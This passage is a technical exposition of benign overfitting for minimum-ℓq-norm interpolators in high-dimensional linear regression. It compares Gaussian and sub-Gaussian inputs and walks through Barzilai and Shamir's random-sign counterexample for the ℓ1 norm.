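G and ε are nearly orthogonal, with squared lengths of about n and σ²n, so this is roughly

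‖h‖² + σ² ≤ (Hᵀh)²/n.

The left side is the test error. The bound on the right side uses the dual norm ‖u‖_*, which is the largest value of bᵀu over all b with ‖b‖ ≤ 1. If an interpolator has norm at most B, its test error is at most about B²(E‖x‖_*)²/n.

A convex version of the same theorem shows that some interpolator has norm at most about ‖β‖ + σ√n/E‖x‖_*. Using this value for B gives

σ² + excess risk ≤ (σ + ‖β‖ E‖x‖_*/√n)², approximately.

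As in the Euclidean case, the full theorem treats a few strong directions separately. It splits Σ into a strong part Σ₁ and a weak part Σ₂ with orthogonal spans. Let x₂ be a Gaussian vector with covariance Σ₂, and let v be a vector of norm 1 that attains vᵀx₂ = ‖x₂‖_*. The excess risk goes to zero if

- rank(Σ₁)/n → 0,
- ‖β‖ E‖x₂‖_*/√n → 0,
- r → ∞, where r is (E‖x₂‖_*)² divided by the largest value of bᵀΣ₂b over ‖b‖ ≤ 1,
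- R/n → ∞, where R is the square of E‖x₂‖_*/E√(vᵀΣ₂v).

There is also a technical condition on v, which always holds for the Euclidean norm. For that norm, r and R are close to the usual effective ranks.

The comparison theorem in this proof requires Gaussian inputs, but the noise only has to be sub-Gaussian. Koehler and colleagues expected a version of their Euclidean bound to hold for non-Gaussian inputs too.

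The conditions are hard to meet for the ℓ1 norm. Its dual norm is the largest absolute coordinate, so with independent weak features of equal variance, r and R are both about 2 log p. The theorem therefore guarantees benign overfitting only if log p grows faster than n.

### Sub-Gaussian inputs for exponents above 1

Barzilai and Shamir prove benign overfitting for any fixed q > 1, including q = ∞, when the inputs have independent sub-Gaussian coordinates and the noise is sub-Gaussian. Suppose that k signal coordinates carry all the nonzero entries of β, and that the other m coordinates are weak, each with variance v². Define the dual exponent q′ by 1/q + 1/q′ = 1. Up to logarithmic factors, Theorem 1 requires k ≪ n and

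v² m^(2/q′) k^max(2/q − 1, 0) ≪ n ≪ m^min(2/q′, 1).

The first inequality prevents the interpolator from shrinking the signal too much. The second lets the weak coordinates absorb the label noise with little effect on predictions. For q = 2, these conditions match those of Bartlett and colleagues, and for q ≥ 2 they match the Gaussian conditions of Koehler and colleagues.

The table applies the condition, ignoring constants and logarithms, to the earlier example with n = 100, ten coordinates of variance 1 and 10,000 coordinates of variance 0.001.

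| q | q′ | Left side | Right side | Is n = 100 in between? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ∞ | 1 | 100,000 | 10,000 | No |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | 10,000 | Yes |
| 1.5 | 3 | 1.0 | 464 | Yes |
| 1.1 | 11 | 0.04 | 5.3 | No |

For q = ∞ the weak coordinates have too much total variance, and for q = 1.1 there are too few of them. The conditions are sufficient but not necessary, so a "No" doesn't prove that overfitting is harmful.

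The proof starts by fixing the coefficients b₁ on the signal coordinates. The weak coordinates must then fit the residual z = y − X₁b₁, where X₁ and X₂ contain the signal and weak columns of X. By convex duality, the smallest ℓ_q norm that does this is

g(z) = max zᵀλ subject to ‖X₂ᵀλ‖_q′ ≤ 1,

where λ has one entry per sample.

With Gaussian inputs, rotation invariance again makes X₂ᵀλ behave like the weak part of one input multiplied by ‖λ‖. In high dimension, its q′-norm is therefore close to κ‖λ‖, where κ is of order v m^(1/q′). The constraint is nearly ‖λ‖ ≤ 1/κ, which gives

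g(z) ≈ ‖z‖/κ.

So although the original problem uses the ℓ_q norm, the norm of the weak coefficients needed to fit a residual z depends on the Euclidean length of z. Since ‖z‖² is about n times the test error of b₁, minimising this norm amounts to least squares on the signal coordinates. The first inequality in the theorem makes it large enough to dominate the norm of b₁. The weak coefficients then have norm about σ√n/κ and add at most about σ²n/m^min(2/q′, 1) to the risk. This added term is small under the second inequality.

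For other inputs, each coordinate of X₂ᵀλ is a sum of n independent variables weighted by the entries of λ. If no entry of λ dominates, the central limit theorem makes this sum nearly Gaussian and the same κ applies. If λ has only one nonzero entry, the sum has a single nonzero term and need not be close to Gaussian. For random-sign inputs, ‖X₂ᵀλ‖_q′ is then smaller than the Gaussian value by a factor of (E|G|^q′)^(1/q′), where G is now a standard normal variable. This factor is 1 for q = 2, where only the variance matters. It rises to 1.17 for q = 1.5 and 2.07 for q = 1.1, and grows without bound as q approaches 1.

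The constraint therefore allows a longer λ along the coordinate axes than in other directions. Barzilai and Shamir show that this has little effect when q is fixed above 1. Because the label noise is independent and sub-Gaussian, the largest entry of z is only of order √(log n), while the length of z is of order √n. Concentrating λ on a few samples therefore does little to increase zᵀλ. After rescaling, they remove every entry of λ above roughly n^(−1/4), which barely changes zᵀλ and leaves a vector to which the central limit theorem applies.

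The guaranteed rate is slower for sub-Gaussian inputs. With k = 10 signal coordinates of equal variance, n = 10,000 and a failure probability of 1%, one term in the risk bound is 0.22 times an unspecified constant. For the Euclidean norm, the corresponding variance term k/n is 0.001.

Theorem 1 doesn't cover inputs with identity covariance, because with v = 1 its two inequalities contradict each other. For q between 1 and 2, overfitting can still be benign in this case. Kur and Bizeul (2026) prove this in *Minimum Norm Interpolation via the Local Theory of Banach Spaces*. They assume

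- independent, identically distributed input coordinates that are symmetric and sub-Gaussian,
- a bounded number of nonzero entries in β,
- Gaussian label noise, although they note that most of their results also hold for random-sign or log-concave noise.

For fixed q, and p between n and n^(q′/2) up to logarithms, the excess risk has one part from shrinking and distorting the signal, of order at most p^(2q−2)/n^q, and another from fitting the noise, of order at most n/p. For q = 1.5 and p = n^1.25, both parts are of order n^(−1/4). For q = 1.1 and p = n^1.75, they are of order n^(−3/4).

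Smaller exponents give faster rates but much larger constants, especially without Gaussian inputs. The constant in the noise term is C^(1/(q−1)) for Gaussian inputs and at least (C/(q−1))^(1/(q−1)) in the sub-Gaussian bound. If C were 2 in both, then at q = 1.1 the constant would be about 1,000 for Gaussian inputs and at least about 10 trillion in the sub-Gaussian bound.

### The ℓ1 norm with Gaussian inputs

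Kur and Pathak analyze the ℓ1 interpolator through the polytope P, the convex hull of the p columns of X and their negatives. The smallest ℓ1 norm among coefficient vectors that fit a vector z exactly is the smallest factor by which P must be scaled to contain z.

With Gaussian inputs, identity covariance and p much larger than n, P is close to a ball of radius √(2 log(p/n)). The noise vector has length about σ√n, so fitting it takes an ℓ1 norm of about σ√(n/(2 log(p/n))). The solution uses n columns, which are the corners of one face of P, and its coefficients behave like exponential variables rescaled to a fixed sum. Their sum of squares is therefore about 2/n times the squared ℓ1 norm, which gives

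excess risk ≈ σ²/log(p/n).

Kur and Pathak credit this rate to Wang and colleagues, who used the convex Gaussian min–max theorem to prove it for sparse β in 2022. Overfitting is benign here, but the risk falls slowly. It is about 0.22σ² when p = 100n and reaches 0.1σ² only when p is about 22,000n.

Kur and Pathak's proof assumes that both the inputs and the noise are Gaussian, but the assumption on the inputs matters more. The proof uses an exact formula for the distribution of a face of P, which Fleury derived for Gaussian columns, and rotation invariance to show that P is nearly a ball. They explain that for sub-Gaussian inputs, the available tools control the shape of P only up to a constant factor, so the same method bounds the excess risk by a constant but doesn't show that it vanishes.

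### A failure with random signs

For the ℓ1 norm, Barzilai and Shamir construct sub-Gaussian data on which the excess risk grows with n. The first input coordinate is a random sign, and the others are independent random signs multiplied by some v < 1. They set β = 0 and take the dimension p to be greater than 2n·2ⁿ.

A column with n entries has 2ⁿ possible sign patterns. With p this large, every pattern appears among the weak columns with probability at least 1 − e^(−n). The convex hull of these columns is then a cube that extends a distance v from its centre along each axis, whereas Gaussian columns give nearly a ball. The ℓ1 norm needed to fit z is ‖z‖_∞/v, which depends only on the largest absolute entry of z. In the dual problem, ‖X₂ᵀλ‖_∞ equals v times the ℓ1 norm of λ.

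The interpolator therefore chooses its first coefficient, b₁, to minimise

|b₁| + (1/v) maxᵢ |yᵢ − xᵢ₁b₁|.

With Gaussian weak coordinates, the Euclidean length of the residual vector would replace the maximum. Since xᵢ₁ is 1 or −1, |yᵢ − xᵢ₁b₁| equals |xᵢ₁yᵢ − b₁|. The b₁ that minimizes the largest of these is the midpoint between the largest and smallest xᵢ₁yᵢ, which a single extreme label can move a long way. Least squares would instead use the average of all the xᵢ₁yᵢ.

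The noise in the construction makes such labels common enough to matter. Each noise value is positive or negative with equal probability, and its size is a, except with probability 1/n, when it is a(1 + √(log n)). The number a is chosen slightly below σ so that the variance is σ². This noise is sub-Gaussian, with a scale at most 4σ for every n.

With probability at least 1/e, exactly one of the n labels has the larger noise. The midpoint is then at least a√(log n)/2 away from the true value of zero. After allowing for the chance that some sign pattern is missing, Theorem 2 concludes that, with probability at least 1/5, every minimum-ℓ1-norm interpolator has

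excess risk ≥ σ² log(n)/9.

For n = 100, the calculation with one large noise value gives an excess risk of at least 1.06σ², compared with about 0.01σ² for least squares on the first coordinate alone.

Gaussian inputs with the same covariance give the opposite result. When log p grows faster than n, the conditions of Koehler and colleagues hold and the excess risk goes to zero, even with this noise distribution. Theorem 2 has no upper limit on p, so the random-sign inputs still fail in that regime. (Just above p = 2n·2ⁿ, log p is only about 0.7n, and the Gaussian guarantee doesn't apply.)

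Barzilai and Shamir also plot two-dimensional slices of the dual norm for n = 12 and 4,096 weak coordinates. The level sets are nearly circular for q = 1, 2 and ∞ when the inputs are Gaussian, but their shape depends strongly on q when the inputs are random signs.

### Whether the failure reaches moderate dimensions

The dimension in Theorem 2 is about 42 million for n = 20 and 2.5 × 10³² for n = 100, which is far too large to be practical.

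The conclusion that every minimum-norm interpolator fails also depends on the special noise. With Gaussian noise, the midpoint has a variance of about 0.41σ²/log n, so the error in the first coefficient would slowly go to zero. At n = 100 it would be about 0.09σ², nine times the least-squares error but far below 1.06σ². The total risk would then depend on the weak coefficients, which differ among the many interpolators that tie for the smallest ℓ1 norm. Some put half their weight on one column and have an excess risk above σ², while others spread the weight so widely that the weak coordinates add almost nothing to the risk.

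More general bounds exist for moderate dimensions, but they don't establish benign overfitting. *On the robustness of minimum norm interpolators and regularized empirical risk minimizers* (Chinot, Löffler and van de Geer, 2020) assumes only a weak small-ball condition on the inputs. For some positive constants c and δ, the absolute value of every projection must exceed c times its root mean square with probability at least δ. Bounded kurtosis implies this condition, so random signs satisfy it. The paper places no conditions on the noise, which may even depend on the inputs.

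The bound on the excess risk is the larger of two terms. The first term is 8/(c²δ) times the average squared noise, and it doesn't vanish as n grows. Even for Gaussian inputs and the best choice of c, the multiplier is about 24. The second depends on the norm needed to fit the noise and, in general, on the norm of β.

When the noise is adversarial, no method can do better than a constant multiple of the noise level, because an adversary could set ε = Xh for some vector h and make the labels identical to noiseless labels from β + h. Independent noise is easier to handle. Chinot and colleagues conjectured that the ℓ1 interpolator's excess risk stays of order σ² even when the inputs and noise are independent Gaussians, but this was disproved by showing that the risk is of order σ²/log(p/n).

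Their analysis does help to locate where the largest noise value starts to matter. For independent, identically distributed features with at least log p moments, the ℓ1 error bound replaces the length ‖ε‖ of the noise vector with

‖ε‖ + √(log(p/n)) ‖ε‖_∞.

Chinot and colleagues note that this bound is tight in general and give random signs as an example. One reason is that, with sign features, each entry of Xb is at most ‖b‖₁ in absolute value, so fitting the noise requires an ℓ1 norm of at least ‖ε‖_∞. In the counterexample with n = 100 and one large noise value, the second term equals the first when p is about 6 million, far below 2ⁿ. If p grows only as a fixed power of n, the second term becomes negligible.

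The largest noise value is therefore unlikely to cause the same failure when p is a moderate power of n. But these results don't settle whether the ℓ1 interpolator overfits benignly on random signs in that range. The bounds don't show that the excess risk vanishes there, and Kur and Pathak's method gives only a constant bound for sub-Gaussian inputs.

In a small simulation by Barzilai and Shamir, ℓ1 interpolation does badly with far fewer features. The simulation uses n = 75 samples and p = 2,000 features cos(jt)/j, where t is uniform between 0 and π. The labels are cos(3t) plus Gaussian noise, so only one true coefficient is nonzero, which would normally favour the ℓ1 norm. Yet the ℓ1 interpolator predicts much worse than the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ interpolators. All 2,000 features are functions of the single variable t, so the poor result could come from their dependence rather than the mechanism in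 Theorem 2.
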